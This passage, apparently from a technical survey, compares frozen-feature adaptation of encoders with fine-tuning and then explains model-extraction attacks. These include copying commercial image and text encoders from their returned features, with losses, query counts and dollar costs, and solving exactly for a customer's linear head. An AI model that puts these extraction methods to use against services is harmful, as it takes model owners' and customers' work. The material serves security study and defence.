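where dᵢᵢ is the distance from the moved image to its correct name, dᵢⱼ is its distance to name j, and the sum covers the k nearest names, usually three. The margin mᵢⱼ is a quarter of one minus the cosine similarity of the two names, so categories with similar names need less separation. For two names with a similarity of 0.8, the margin is 0.05. If an image is 0.90 from the right name and 0.92 from the wrong one, it already gets the right label, but the loss is still 0.03 and training pushes the wrong name further away.

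| Accuracy with 16 labelled images per category | ImageNet | Aircraft | Textures | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP, category names only | 62.8% | 22.1% | 45.1% | 83.9% |
| After Procrustes | 52.5% | 27.9% | 63.4% | 78.8% |
| After the pull towards the identity | 64.8% | 29.1% | 65.8% | 85.5% |
| After refinement | 71.7% | 45.1% | 72.7% | 87.5% |
| Refinement alone, without Procrustes | 71.6% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 87.2% |

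The last row suggests that the refinement accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Starting from the Procrustes solution adds 1.7 points on aircraft and very little elsewhere. Part of the gain over plain CLIP can be had without adapting its features, because writing "a photo of a" before each category name raises CLIP's ImageNet accuracy to 66.7%.

With that phrase and five differently cropped copies of each training image, LFA reached 72.61% on ImageNet, compared with 71.92% for CoOp, a prompt-learning method that needs the weights. On the same graphics processor, LFA took 3 minutes 9 seconds, most of it spent computing the features, and CoOp took 3 hours 22 minutes. Over all 11 collections, LFA averaged 81.2% and CoOp 79.7%, although CoOp was slightly ahead on cars, pets and food. Neither method changes the encoder's weights, so these results do not show how much full fine-tuning would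 have gained.

LFA has two drawbacks that its average results don't show. Each cropped copy of an image requires a separate query, so using five crops increases the number of ImageNet queries from 16,000 to 80,000, but it improved the average over the 11 collections by only 0.3 points. Fitting W to some categories can also make CLIP worse at others. After training on one set of aircraft types, LFA recognised 30.7% of pictures of the remaining types, compared with 36.3% for plain CLIP. Ouali and colleagues keep a second, more conservative W for unseen categories, which raised LFA's score to 32.3%.

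LFA can combine encoders from different owners, even if they were not trained together. Ouali and colleagues paired image features from MoCo v3 with vectors for the category names from OpenAI's text-embedding service. Average accuracy was 66.9% with LFA, compared with 60.0% with a linear head. On cars, LFA reached 45.4%, compared with 18.8% for the linear head.

### The accuracy cost against fine-tuning

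Full fine-tuning changes the encoder as well as the head. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared it with training only a linear head. They tested both methods on familiar data, which came from the same source as the training data, and on shifted data, which had the same categories but came from elsewhere, such as satellite images of Africa and Europe for a model trained on North America.

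Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on data similar to the training data, compared with 82.9% for linear heads, but linear heads did better on shifted data, averaging 66.2% compared with 59.3%. On artistic renditions of ImageNet categories, the linear head's accuracy was 70.6% and the fine-tuned model's was 52.4%.

A small example shows how fine-tuning can do this damage. Suppose the right answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂, the encoder returns the single feature h = x₁ + x₂, and all the training inputs have x₂ = 0. Training a linear head alone teaches it to multiply h by 2, which is correct for every input, including those where x₂ is not zero. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder's weight on x₁, but not its weight on x₂, because x₂ is always zero in training. If the head starts at zero and training takes very small steps, the weight on x₁ grows to about 1.60 and the head to about 1.25. Their product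 is 2, so the model is correct on the training inputs, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it now returns about 1.25 instead of 2.

The linear head does better here because the original feature was already right. With an older, weaker encoder, Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning was more accurate on both familiar and shifted animal pictures (71% against 66% on the shifted ones). Fine-tuning also did better when the shifted data closely resembled the training data. The best results came from training a linear head first and then fine-tuning everything, which averaged 85.7% accuracy on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data. A customer with access only to the features can't do the second step.

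Encoders have improved a great deal since then. According to *DINOv3* (2025), a linear head on the largest DINOv3 encoder, which has 7 billion weights, correctly classified 88.4% of ImageNet photographs and 91.1% of the artistic renditions. Linear heads on two other recent encoders, SigLIP 2 and PEcore, did slightly better on both. These scores are far above those of Kumar and colleagues, who used a much smaller encoder.

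Frozen features can also be good enough for harder tasks if the service returns more of them. DINOv3 trained a 100-million-weight decoder on its frozen encoder to find objects in photographs. The system scored 65.6 on a standard test, while the best fine-tuned system in the comparison scored 65.4. But the decoder reads a separate vector for each small patch of the picture. At the resolution used, a square picture has more than 16,000 patches, each with 4,096 features, so an owner who offered this would reveal far more than one vector per image.

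Text classifiers show the same trade-off. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) tested RoBERTa-large, a text encoder from 2019, on 11 classification tasks. With 512 labelled texts per task, a linear head on the usual final features averaged 87.2%, and full fine-tuning averaged 93.2%. With up to 8,192 labels, the scores were 91.3% and 94.7%, so the gap narrowed from 6.0 to 3.4 percentage points.

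Uddin and colleagues then collected many more features for each text. Their method places the text in sentences with a blank to fill, such as "It was ___", reads the encoder's last 12 layers and chooses among 113 candidate heads, all fitted by exact formulas. With 512 labels, it averaged 93.8% on the 11 tasks, slightly above fine-tuning. Those tasks had influenced the design, so six new tasks are a better test. On these, the method scored 70.7%, fine-tuning 70.2% and the ordinary linear head 63.0%. Much of the frozen encoder's apparent weakness therefore came from using too few of its features. With 8,192 labels on the new tasks, however, a fine-tuning method that also used a fill-in sentence beat the frozen approach by 1.3 points.

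Those extra features required running the encoder 17 times for each text and reading 216 vectors of 1,024 numbers instead of one. The method does not work with a service that returns only the final vector, and returning all 216 would give anyone trying to copy the model much more data to train on.

### Subjects where features fall short

Average scores on everyday photographs are a poor guide to performance on specialised tasks. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that linear heads on an image encoder with 307 million weights reached 96.5% accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite photographs, 49.6% on aircraft types and 2.1% on RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells. Taking the features from inside the last layer instead of its output raised accuracy on food images from 73.2% to 80.5%, but accuracy on RxRx1 was still only 2.2%.

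Guthrie and colleagues tried to identify power plants, airports and other infrastructure in satellite images with ten-metre pixels. They report F1, which falls when a classifier misses items or raises false alarms, averaged over ten categories. With DINOv3, a linear head scored 37.6 and fine-tuning scored 57.9. With SatlasPretrain S2, an encoder trained specially on satellite images, the scores were 24.3 and 55.9. None of the linear heads matched a small network that the researchers trained from scratch on the same images, which scored 39.2.

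The frozen features may be somewhat better than these scores indicate. Guthrie and colleagues trained all the linear heads with the same settings but adjusted the fine-tuning settings for each family of models. Some encoders also received fewer colour bands than they were built for. Still, the differences are large. One of the encoders, Google's AlphaEarth Foundations, is available as a ready-made map of 64 features for each place and year, so nobody outside Google can fine-tune it.

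In chest radiography, a small model the customer can tune may work better than a very large one they cannot. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) used 816,183 X-rays from seven collections and found that features from the frozen DINOv3 encoder, which has 7 billion weights, did worse than fully fine-tuned models with 86 to 89 million. A hospital with enough labelled scans and a suitable open model should therefore test fine-tuning that model before paying for features. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) lists outlining tumours and detecting rare diseases as tasks that often need fine-tuning.

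### How to recognise missing information

If the encoder gives two different inputs the same features, every head gives them the same answer. The usual sign of missing information is a linear head whose loss stops falling while it still gets many of its training examples wrong. Longer training will not help, because every local minimum of its loss is a global minimum. Kumar and colleagues proved, for a simplified linear model, that when the features miss part of what determines the answer, no linear head fits the training data, but fine-tuning can.

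A good score on the training set is much weaker evidence, because a linear head with 2,048 features can usually fit any labels, even random ones, for up to about 4,000 images. If a head does well on the training set but badly on the validation set, it may have too few examples, or the features may be useless for the task. Adding labeled images helps to tell which, because validation accuracy should rise if examples were lacking and stay near chance if the features are useless.

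A high training error can also mean that the features contain the information in a form a linear head cannot use. The customer can check this by training a small neural network on the stored vectors. If that also fails on the validation set, the customer can train a modest network on the original inputs. If this network succeeds, the input contains the information and the encoder has lost it.

*Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* reports a large test of this kind. The researchers added small artificial marks to half of the X-rays and trained heads to tell the altered ones from the rest. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a head scores a random altered image higher than a random unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5. For a fine grid pattern 32 pixels wide, heads using the features of five encoders scored between 0.50 and 0.53.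 A simple classifier given the raw pixels around the mark was almost perfect.

The encoders lost the pattern when they combined the whole picture into one vector. Features from only the patches covering the mark gave an AUC of at least 0.999. Averaging the features of all patches did not help, so a customer would need to know where the mark was.

The problem was milder for real lesions. With RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on radiology images, the AUC was 0.85 for larger nodules and 0.61 for smaller ones. In one collection, the same encoder reached 0.90 for enlarged hearts, which a radiologist can judge from the overall shape. A hospital that tested the service only on conditions like this would not learn that it missed small nodules. The validation set therefore needs enough examples of the smallest findings that matter, with a separate score for them.

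### Google's chest X-ray service

Google ran a service called CXR Foundation that turned chest X-rays into features for building custom models (Google Health, 2022, terms of use last modified 25 May). Google kept the encoder on its servers, and researchers used the features to train their own classifiers.

Google later released the weights of its X-ray, skin and pathology encoders in response to demand from users. *Helping everyone build AI for healthcare applications with open foundation models* (Thelin and Kirmizibayrak, November 2024) reports that universities, hospitals and drug companies had used the hosted models for two years. Many wanted to download the models because they had data that could not leave their institutions, and others wanted to move from research towards clinical use. Google named fine-tuning for better performance as one benefit of the downloadable versions.

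Customers can still use CXR Foundation through its features, but Google's *CXR Foundation serving API* guide now describes sending requests to an endpoint that customers set up themselves. For each X-ray, the encoder returns 32 vectors of 768 numbers, or 32 shorter vectors in the same embedding space as text.

In its account, Google does not mention copying as a reason for the release. Its experience shows that a feature interface can suit the owner but still be unusable for some intended customers, because keeping the labels at the hospital was not enough when the rules also forbade sending the images.

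### When the provider changes the encoder

A head works only with the encoder it was trained on. Even if a new encoder produced the same features in a different order, the head's weights would multiply the wrong numbers. In practice, retraining changes the features more than that. Google states that the vectors from its gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 models are incompatible, and that customers who switch must reprocess all their existing data. Both models return 3,072 numbers by default, so an old head would accept the new vectors and produce wrong answers without an error message.

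Customers may have little choice about when to switch. In *Older Embedding models will be discontinued on Oct 30, 2025*, the software developer intrafusion quoted an email from Google announcing that four embedding models would start returning errors on October 30, 2025. In February 2026, developers asked in the forum thread *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* why two models had stopped working, and a reply confirmed that Google had deprecated both. A customer with 30 heads on one of those encoders would have had to retrain and test all 30.

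Customers can prepare for a change of encoder by keeping the original inputs as well as the vectors, since they will need to send those inputs to the new encoder. The contract should fix the encoder version, require notice before its withdrawal, and provide a period when the old and new versions both run, so that the customer can compare new heads with old ones on the same live cases. Customers can also send the service a small fixed set of inputs every day and compare the results with stored vectors to detect unannounced changes.

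## Copying an encoder by querying it for features

A customer who has stored the features of 100,000 images to train a head could also use those features to train a copy of the encoder.

### Why features teach a copy more than labels

A copy can learn far more from a feature vector than from a label, and the difference is greatest when the attacker's images are very unlike the original model's training data. Suppose a classifier covers ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and an attacker sends it photographs of house numbers. It will return wrong labels such as "ship" or "frog", from which a copy can learn little. The features of the same photographs still reflect their shapes, colours and textures.

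*Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) compared copying from labels with copying from features, using small encoders trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories. When the attacker also used CIFAR-10 images as queries, a copy trained on labels agreed with the original on 71.2% of test images, and one trained on features agreed on 78.5%. When the attacker used images of house numbers instead, agreement was 19.2% from labels and 50.7% from features. Random guessing would give about 10%.

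Dziedzic and colleagues made a similar comparison and then tried the copies on other tasks. The copy trained on features classified 75.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 66.9% for the copy trained on labels. The gap was much wider when they fitted new heads for reading house numbers, with 69.6% for the copy trained on features and 38.1% for the other. An attacker who wants a general-purpose encoder therefore gains more from features than one would expect from the CIFAR-10 scores alone.

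### The attack and its losses

The attacker sends inputs x₁ to x_N to the service, stores the feature vector f(xᵢ) returned for each, and trains a local encoder g to match these vectors. The encoder g may start from random weights or from a public model, and its architecture can differ from that of f. If g's output has fewer dimensions than f's, a trainable linear layer at the end can map it to the same number.

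The simplest measure of closeness is the squared error,

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)‖².

Another is the cosine distance, which uses the cosine similarity s from the nearest-neighbour head:

(1/N) Σᵢ [1 − s(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ))].

Cosine distance ignores the length of the vectors. If the original returns (3, 4) and the copy returns (6, 8), the squared error is 25 but the cosine distance is zero. In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that this can matter a good deal when they copied an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and used the copy to recognise traffic signs. Accuracy was 79.4% when they trained the copy on the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between vectors and 61.1% when they used cosine distance. Many commercial text services, however, return vectors of length 1. If both vectors have length 1, then ‖g − f‖² = 2 − 2s(g, f), so the squared error is twice the cosine distance and the choice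 makes no real difference.

Both losses treat each image separately, so a copy can get a low loss while missing what distinguishes one image from another. Suppose the original's vectors for two photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and a copy returns the same vector, halfway between them, for both. The copy's similarity to each target is 0.995, so its cosine distance is only 0.005, but no head could use its output to tell the two photographs apart.

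A contrastive loss penalises this. It is low only if the copy's vector for an image is closer to the original's vector for that image than to the vectors for other images. Sha and colleagues' attack, Cont-Steal, makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and gives one to the original and the other to the copy. If fᵢ and gᵢ are the resulting vectors, the loss for image i is

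−log [ exp(s(gᵢ, fᵢ)/τ) / ( Σₖ exp(s(gᵢ, fₖ)/τ) + Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(s(gᵢ, gₖ)/τ) ) ],

where the sums run over a batch of images and τ is a small number, the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more small differences in similarity count. In the example with two photographs and τ = 0.01, the loss is about 1.3 for the bad copy and 0.24 for a perfect one.

Contrastive losses have done well on images, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Sha and colleagues compared several attacks on one encoder, querying it with photographs from STL-10, a different collection. Plain squared error gave 49.9% agreement and Cont-Steal 82.9%. But StolenEncoder, the attack by Liu and colleagues, reached 76.6% with a simple distance and altered images, so much of Cont-Steal's advantage over plain squared error may come from altering the images. Dziedzic and colleagues found a large benefit in one experiment and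 none in another. With 200,000 queries to an encoder trained on ImageNet, a copy trained with a contrastive loss scored 79.0% on CIFAR-10 and one trained with squared error 56.1%. With 9,000 queries to a smaller encoder, both losses gave 75.5%.

For text, the simple cosine-distance loss may work better than a contrastive loss. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, trained copies of a commercial text encoder on 100,000 examples. The copy trained with cosine distance had an average search score of 52.1, and the copies trained with a contrastive loss at two temperatures scored 47.1 and 21.2. The researchers suggest that the contrastive loss did worse because their training texts were too similar, since it pushes apart every pair of texts in a batch, even two answers to the same question. A better temperature might have narrowed the gap.

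Simple losses also make training easier to run. In *LEAF*, Vujanic and Rückstiess (2025) make small text encoders from large ones by minimising the distance between their vectors. The method works well with batches of 32 texts, while contrastive training may use batches of 2,048 or even 32,768. Their explanation is that the distance loss gives the small model a target for every number in the vector, whereas contrastive training only indicates which texts should be closer together. They trained each model on a single graphics processor in at most 100 hours.

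An owner who returns only similarity scores between texts, keeping the vectors private, still gives a copy something to learn from. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes a loss that matches only such scores. The larger model's similarity between search question i and text j is tᵢⱼ. A softmax of tᵢⱼ/τ over a set of candidate texts turns these scores into probabilities, and training moves the smaller model's probabilities towards these. The paper combines this loss with ordinary contrastive training, so its results do not show how good a copy the scores alone would produce.

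### Copies of image encoders

Dziedzic and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained without labels on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. After 200,000 queries, a linear head on their copy scored 90.5% on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), compared with 91.9% on the original. But Fashion-MNIST is too easy to be a good test, since a much worse copy, with only 55.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, still scored 82.1% on it. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the 200,000-query copy scored 53.4% and the original 71.5%. Another 50,000 queries raised the copy's score to 57.0%.

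The same researchers needed only 9,000 queries to make a copy that scored 76.9% on CIFAR-10, where the original scored 79.0%. This original was a smaller encoder trained on CIFAR-10, and the queries were images from the same dataset's test set. A query count means little unless we also know which images the attacker sent. With pictures of house numbers, 10,000 queries produced a copy that scored 60.4%, and 50,000 produced one that scored 70.9%.

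An attacker can train on many altered versions of each image, but asking the service for the features of every version would be expensive. StolenEncoder avoids this by exploiting the way many image encoders learn. Their training pushes them to give an image and its altered versions similar features, so the attacker can query the original image once and reuse the answer. The loss is

(1/N) Σᵢ [ d(f(xᵢ), g(xᵢ)) + λ d(f(xᵢ), g(A(xᵢ))) ],

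where d is the distance between two vectors, A(xᵢ) is a randomly altered version of image i, and λ, usually 20, sets the weight of the second term. Training on 2,500 images for 100 rounds took 2,500 queries instead of 252,500. Accuracy on traffic signs was about the same either way, 79.2% with the shortcut and 79.1% without it.

Liu and colleagues also attacked a paid service, Clarifai's general image encoder, and told the company about the result. They copied the encoder by sending it 5,000 photographs, which cost $16 at $3.20 per thousand. Classifiers built on the copy recognised 58.2% of traffic signs and 88.2% of clothes, compared with 61.0% and 89.6% for classifiers built on Clarifai's own features. Training and testing classifiers for four tasks through the service cost $931.60, enough for about 291,000 queries, or 58 times as many as the attack used.

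A copy of CLIP's image encoder, made by querying the original for features, took 113,000 photographs and 54 hours on one graphics processor. OpenAI had used 400 million pairs of images and texts and about 256,000 processor hours to train the original. The copy kept at least 92% of the original's accuracy on handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers and traffic signs. It did worst on the traffic signs, which have 43 categories (74.5% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for the original). These four tasks cover very little of what CLIP can do.

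Sha and colleagues also copied three large public image encoders: CLIP's, ViT and MAE. They fitted CIFAR-10 heads to the originals and the copies and compared their predictions. With STL-10 photographs as queries, agreement was 94.2% for ViT, 90.5% for CLIP and 62.4% for MAE. With pictures of clothes, it fell to 69.6%, 59.8% and 50.1%, so the choice of query images matters for large encoders too.

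Sha and colleagues probably underestimate the cost of Cont-Steal. For a small encoder trained on CIFAR-10, they estimate that the attack costs $11.83, including $10 for 10,000 queries, compared with $58.68 for training the same encoder from scratch. But Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, point out that Cont-Steal sends a new altered version of every image in every round of training. Over 100 rounds, which Sha and colleagues used in some of their tests, 10,000 images would take a million queries and cost $1,000, much more than training an encoder this small from scratch.

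As a compromise, Wu and colleagues query about ten altered versions of each image and use the average of their features as a fixed target for the copy. An encoder may give quite different features to altered versions of the same image when that image is unlike its training data, and averaging reduces this variation. Their copy of a CIFAR-10 encoder did slightly better than Cont-Steal's over seven tasks, with 1% of the queries. Their attack on CLIP made 600,000 queries using 60,000 photographs, which would cost $1,920 at Clarifai's price. In their tests on CLIP and an ImageNet encoder, the copies kept between 81% and 99% of the originals' accuracy.

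These attacks mostly assume that the service returns its features unaltered. *BESA* (2025) deals with encoders whose owners perturb the features to hinder copying.

### Copies of OpenAI's and Cohere's text encoders

Text is much cheaper to send than images. Tamber and colleagues trained copies of two paid services, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which returns 3,072 numbers per text, and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, which returns 1,024. They trained on about 8.7 million search questions and short web passages from MS MARCO, a public collection, and set aside another 500,000 to decide when to stop training. They told both companies about the attack more than a month before publishing and kept the copies private.

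The features cost an estimated $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere, or about $9.60 and $7.40 per million texts across all 9.2 million. Counting only the texts used in training, the prices were about $10.10 and $7.80 per million. A million images would have cost $3,200 at Clarifai's rate.

Text services charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, so these prices apply only to short texts. OpenAI charged $0.13 and Cohere $0.10 per million tokens, which implies that the average text had about 74 tokens. At that length, OpenAI's service returned about 320 million numbers per dollar. A million documents of 500 tokens each would cost $65 with OpenAI and $50 with Cohere.

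For the larger copies, computing time cost more than the features. Tamber and colleagues started from two sizes of BERT, a public language encoder. Training the smaller version, with 110 million weights, took 104 hours and cost $77 at $0.74 an hour for a rented graphics processor. Training the larger one, with 340 million, took 268 hours and cost $198. The most expensive copy, the larger one of OpenAI's encoder, cost $286 including the features.

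The researchers tested the copies on search. A search system encodes every document in advance, encodes each question as it arrives, and returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the question's. The scores below are averages over 17 collections from BEIR, a standard set of search tests. A perfect score is 100, and relevant documents count for more the higher they appear in the first ten results.

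| Average BEIR score | Copy encodes questions only | Copy encodes documents only | Copy encodes both | Original encodes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, smaller copy | 51.5 | 46.2 | 45.9 | 52.8 |
| Cohere, larger copy | 51.9 | 47.3 | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| OpenAI, smaller copy | 45.6 | 47.4 | 43.5 | 52.5 |
| OpenAI, larger copy | 47.4 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.5 |

The score of 51.9 nearly matches the original's 52.8, but it still depends on Cohere's encoder, which had processed all the documents. This arrangement would suit a company that has already paid to encode a fixed collection, since it could stop paying for each new question and keep the questions private. A company that keeps adding documents would still need the service. The larger copy on its own scored 47.1, or 89% of the original's score.

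The average also hides large differences between test sets. On two sets of web searches from MS MARCO, the larger Cohere copy averaged 71.8 and the original 71.1. On FEVER, which tests finding evidence for or against a factual claim, the copy scored 70.7 and the original 89.0. All the training texts came from MS MARCO, so training on more varied texts might improve the copy. Tamber and colleagues note that the copy may also be worse at encoding long documents, because MS MARCO passages are a few lines long.

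On familiar material, the attack needed far less data. A copy of Cohere's encoder trained on 100,000 texts averaged 67.5 on the two web-search sets, about 95% of the original's score. At $7.40 per million texts, those 100,000 would cost 74 cents.

Cohere's encoder was easier to copy than OpenAI's. A Cohere copy trained on 100,000 texts did better on web searches than an OpenAI copy trained on 400,000. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's encoder also started from a version of BERT. Cohere publishes a BERT-type tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and the service's limit of 512 tokens is also consistent with BERT. Tamber and colleagues advise companies to start from a model that outsiders cannot guess. The advice is sensible, but it rests on a single comparison, in which the OpenAI copies also had to match vectors three times as long. Cohere had also made copying easier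 by publishing its features for MS MARCO and BEIR, so an attacker could get training targets for free.

### What the copy owes to its public starting point

The comparison with the original does not show how much of a copy's ability came from the service, because BERT had already learned a great deal about language before Tamber and colleagues queried the service. They did not run the obvious control, which is to train the same BERT on the same texts without the service's answers.

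Arctic-Embed, a family of openly available text encoders, includes a model trained from the smaller BERT that averaged 55.1 on a standard set of search tests, compared with 55.4 for OpenAI's encoder and 55.0 for Cohere's. A thief who only wanted a good search encoder of that size could therefore have downloaded this one, and it would probably have been better than either stolen copy.

Three other studies allow a more direct comparison. Liu and colleagues trained an encoder on their 2,500 photographs without using the original encoder. Vujanic and Rückstiess compared their small encoder with an Arctic-Embed model of the same size, trained on the same data and by the same procedure as the larger encoder they copied. *TALAS* (2026) reports several ways of training a model of 22 million weights, some of which use the vectors of Qwen3-Embedding, a recent open encoder. The studies use different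 scores, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

| Study and test | Starting model | Trained without the original's answers | Trained with them | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, traffic signs | random weights | 71.4 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| Vujanic and Rückstiess, BEIR search | 42.3 | 50.9 | 53.9 | 56.1 |
| *TALAS*, average of nine text tasks | 52.6 | 68.8 | 71.9 | 79.3 |

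In each case the original's answers helped, but the copy could reach most of its performance without them. In *TALAS*, training without the larger encoder accounts for 16.2 of the 19.3 points that the small model gained. The figure of 71.9 comes from one of the methods the paper compares, and a better method might increase the original's contribution. The benefit also depends on how well the attacker trains the copy. When Liu and colleagues used the original's features but no altered images, accuracy on traffic signs was 51.5%, compared with the 71.4% they reached with no queries.

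A before-and-after comparison can therefore make copying look more powerful than it is. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports that training a Turkish text encoder to match the vectors of Qwen3-Embedding-8B raised its average search score from 0.236 to 0.593. The starting model had only learned to fill in missing words, so almost any training for search would have improved it. The result still shows that matching features by cosine distance works with a current encoder of 8 billion weights, at least for a developer with unrestricted access to it.

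Training a text encoder for search usually requires pairs of questions and relevant documents, as well as documents that look relevant but are not. Vujanic and Rückstiess needed only about 6.4 million unlabelled texts and the larger encoder's vectors. An attacker who copies a commercial encoder this way avoids much of the work of collecting and labelling training data, even if the finished model is no better than one they could download.

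### What the attacker has at the end

A successful attack produces an encoder with its own weights that behaves like the original on inputs similar to the queries. The copy may have a quite different architecture. Sha and colleagues copied a ResNet-18 into MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, and the copy reached 81.1% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for a copy with the original's architecture. Vujanic and Rückstiess's encoder has 23 million weights, while the encoder it imitates has 109 million.

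The small encoder's vectors also only approximate the original's. The average distance between them was about 0.3, which corresponds to an angle of about 17 degrees because all the vectors have length 1. That is a large error for a copy, but the small encoder still kept 96% of the original's search score because search depends only on the order of the documents, not their exact positions.

A copy may outperform the original on some inputs. Liu and colleagues copied an encoder trained on STL-10. Classifiers trained on the copy's features identified 73.5% of house numbers correctly, compared with 57.0% for classifiers trained on the original's features. They suspect this is because the ImageNet photographs they used as queries were more like house numbers than the original's training images were. An owner therefore cannot conclude that a rival encoder was trained independently just because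 it outperforms their own.

Because a close copy's vectors lie near the original's, customers can use it with documents that the original has already encoded, and perhaps with heads trained on the original's features. They can then leave the service without re-encoding their stored documents, as they would have to with an independent encoder of the same quality. A copy that matches only similarity scores lacks this advantage, since its vectors may point in entirely different directions.

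An approximate copy of an encoder gives an attacker only a small advantage in preparing adversarial examples. Sha and colleagues made such examples on a copy and tried them on the original, whose accuracy fell to between 13.1% and 20.3%, depending on the method. Examples made on an unrelated classifier, trained on house numbers, reduced it to between 19.4% and 24.6%, so an attacker could have done most of the damage without querying the service.

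## Recovering exact parameters from query answers

A copy trained on an encoder's features is only an approximation of that encoder. For some parts of a model, an attacker can instead calculate the exact parameters, up to changes that don't affect the model's answers. The head is the easiest part to recover, and in feature-only adaptation it belongs to the customer.

### Solving for a head

Anyone who knows the features fed to a linear head and the score it returned has a linear equation in the head's parameters, as with the logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. Suppose a head computes f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. An outsider knows that it has the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, but not the values of w₁, w₂ and b. The head returns 1.5 for the features (1, 1), 3.5 for (2, 1) and −0.5 for (1, 3). Going from (1, 1) to (2, 1) raises x₁ by 1 and the score by 2, so w₁ = 2. Going from (1, 1)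 to (1, 3) raises x₂ by 2 and lowers the score by 2, so w₂ = −1. The score for (1, 1) is then 2 − 1 + b = 1.5, so b = 0.5.

Three answers were enough to find three unknowns because the inputs varied in both features. If the outsider had seen (3, 1) instead of (1, 3), the score of 5.5 would have been predictable from the other two scores, and w₂ would have remained unknown.

In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (2021), Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues proved the general version. For a head with n features, n + 1 queries are enough in theory, however many categories it has, because each query returns a score for every category. The proof assumes that the features behave like random points, which almost certainly vary in every direction. In practice, rounding errors can distort a solution based on only n + 1 answers, so the researchers collected more and looked for the parameters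 that best fitted them all.

Earlier attacks of this kind required the attacker to choose a layer's exact input values. To attack a head this way, the attacker would have to find a text or image with a particular feature vector, which is hard. The attack by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues only requires knowing the features, so ordinary inputs are enough.

The attack also works if the service returns log-probabilities, because the constant that separates them from the logits disappears when the attacker subtracts one category's log-probability from another's:

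log pᵢ − log p₁ = (wᵢ − w₁)·x + (bᵢ − b₁).

The attacker can set w₁ and b₁ to zero and solve for the rest. The resulting head has different weights from the original but gives exactly the same probabilities.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested this on heads that used frozen features from BERT, a public language encoder. One task was to judge whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. With 768 features, 769 queries produced a head that agreed with the original on every validation sentence. With a smaller BERT that has 512 features, 513 queries did the same. A second task was to classify how two sentences relate, using three categories. Here the attack needed twice as many queries as there were features, again with 100% agreement. The core of the attack was 20 lines of code.

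The heads in these tests were not very accurate. The larger one for opinions was right 75% of the time, and the larger one for sentence pairs only 43%, where guessing would give about 33%. This matters little for the result, since the equations don't depend on how accurate the head is.

### The customer's head

Feature-only adaptation keeps the encoder's weights on the owner's servers, but it can let others recover the customer's head. Suppose a hospital trains a head on features it buys from an encoder's owner, then offers the tool to clinics through a service that returns probabilities. Another customer of the same encoder can send the same X-rays to both services, getting the features from one and the probabilities from the other. A yes-or-no head on 2,048 features has 2,049 parameters, and solving for them takes the features of 2,049 images. These would cost $6.56 at the $3.20 per thousand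 images that Clarifai charged in Liu and colleagues' test. The encoder's owner could do the same without paying for the features.

The hospital loses the value of its labelled scans, which were used to fit those 2,049 numbers. The attack reveals nothing new about the encoder.

The attack works only if the tool returns precise scores and the attacker knows which encoder and version the hospital uses and how it prepares its images. A hospital that uses its head only internally is not exposed to it. If the tool returns only "yes" or "no", each answer shows which side of a threshold the score fell on, which is much weaker evidence than an equation. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expect rounding the probabilities or adding noise to help too, but they did not test this.

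The hospital is unlikely to detect the attack by looking for strange queries, because the attack works with a small number of ordinary inputs. Real sentences even worked better than random strings in a harder test, where the encoder was no longer the public one. A head recovered from real sentences agreed with the original on 81% of the task's sentences, compared with 63% for a head recovered from the same number of random strings.

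### When the encoder is fine-tuned

If a customer fine-tunes the encoder along with the head, an outsider who has only the public version no longer knows the exact features, so the equations contain errors. These errors grow as fine-tuning moves the encoder further from its starting point. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that agreement on the opinion task fell from 100% to 83% for the larger encoder and 79% for the smaller one, even with 1,821 queries. On sentence pairs, it fell to 44% with about 3,500 queries.

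An earlier attack that trained a copy of the whole model on the original's answers reached about ten points higher agreement on the opinion task, but used 67,349 queries. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues therefore tried combining the two methods. They first trained such a copy, then used its encoder to compute features and solved for the head again. The second step reused the same answers, so it needed no further queries.

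With several thousand queries or more, this improved accuracy in 16 of 18 combinations of task and encoder, though the gain was less than a percentage point in ten of those. With only one or two thousand queries, it usually made the copy slightly worse, probably because the copied encoder was still too inaccurate. Fine-tuning therefore protects a head against algebraic recovery, but not against ordinary copying. A feature-only customer can't use this protection, because their head runs on the same features that every other customer can buy.

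### What logits reveal about the hidden size

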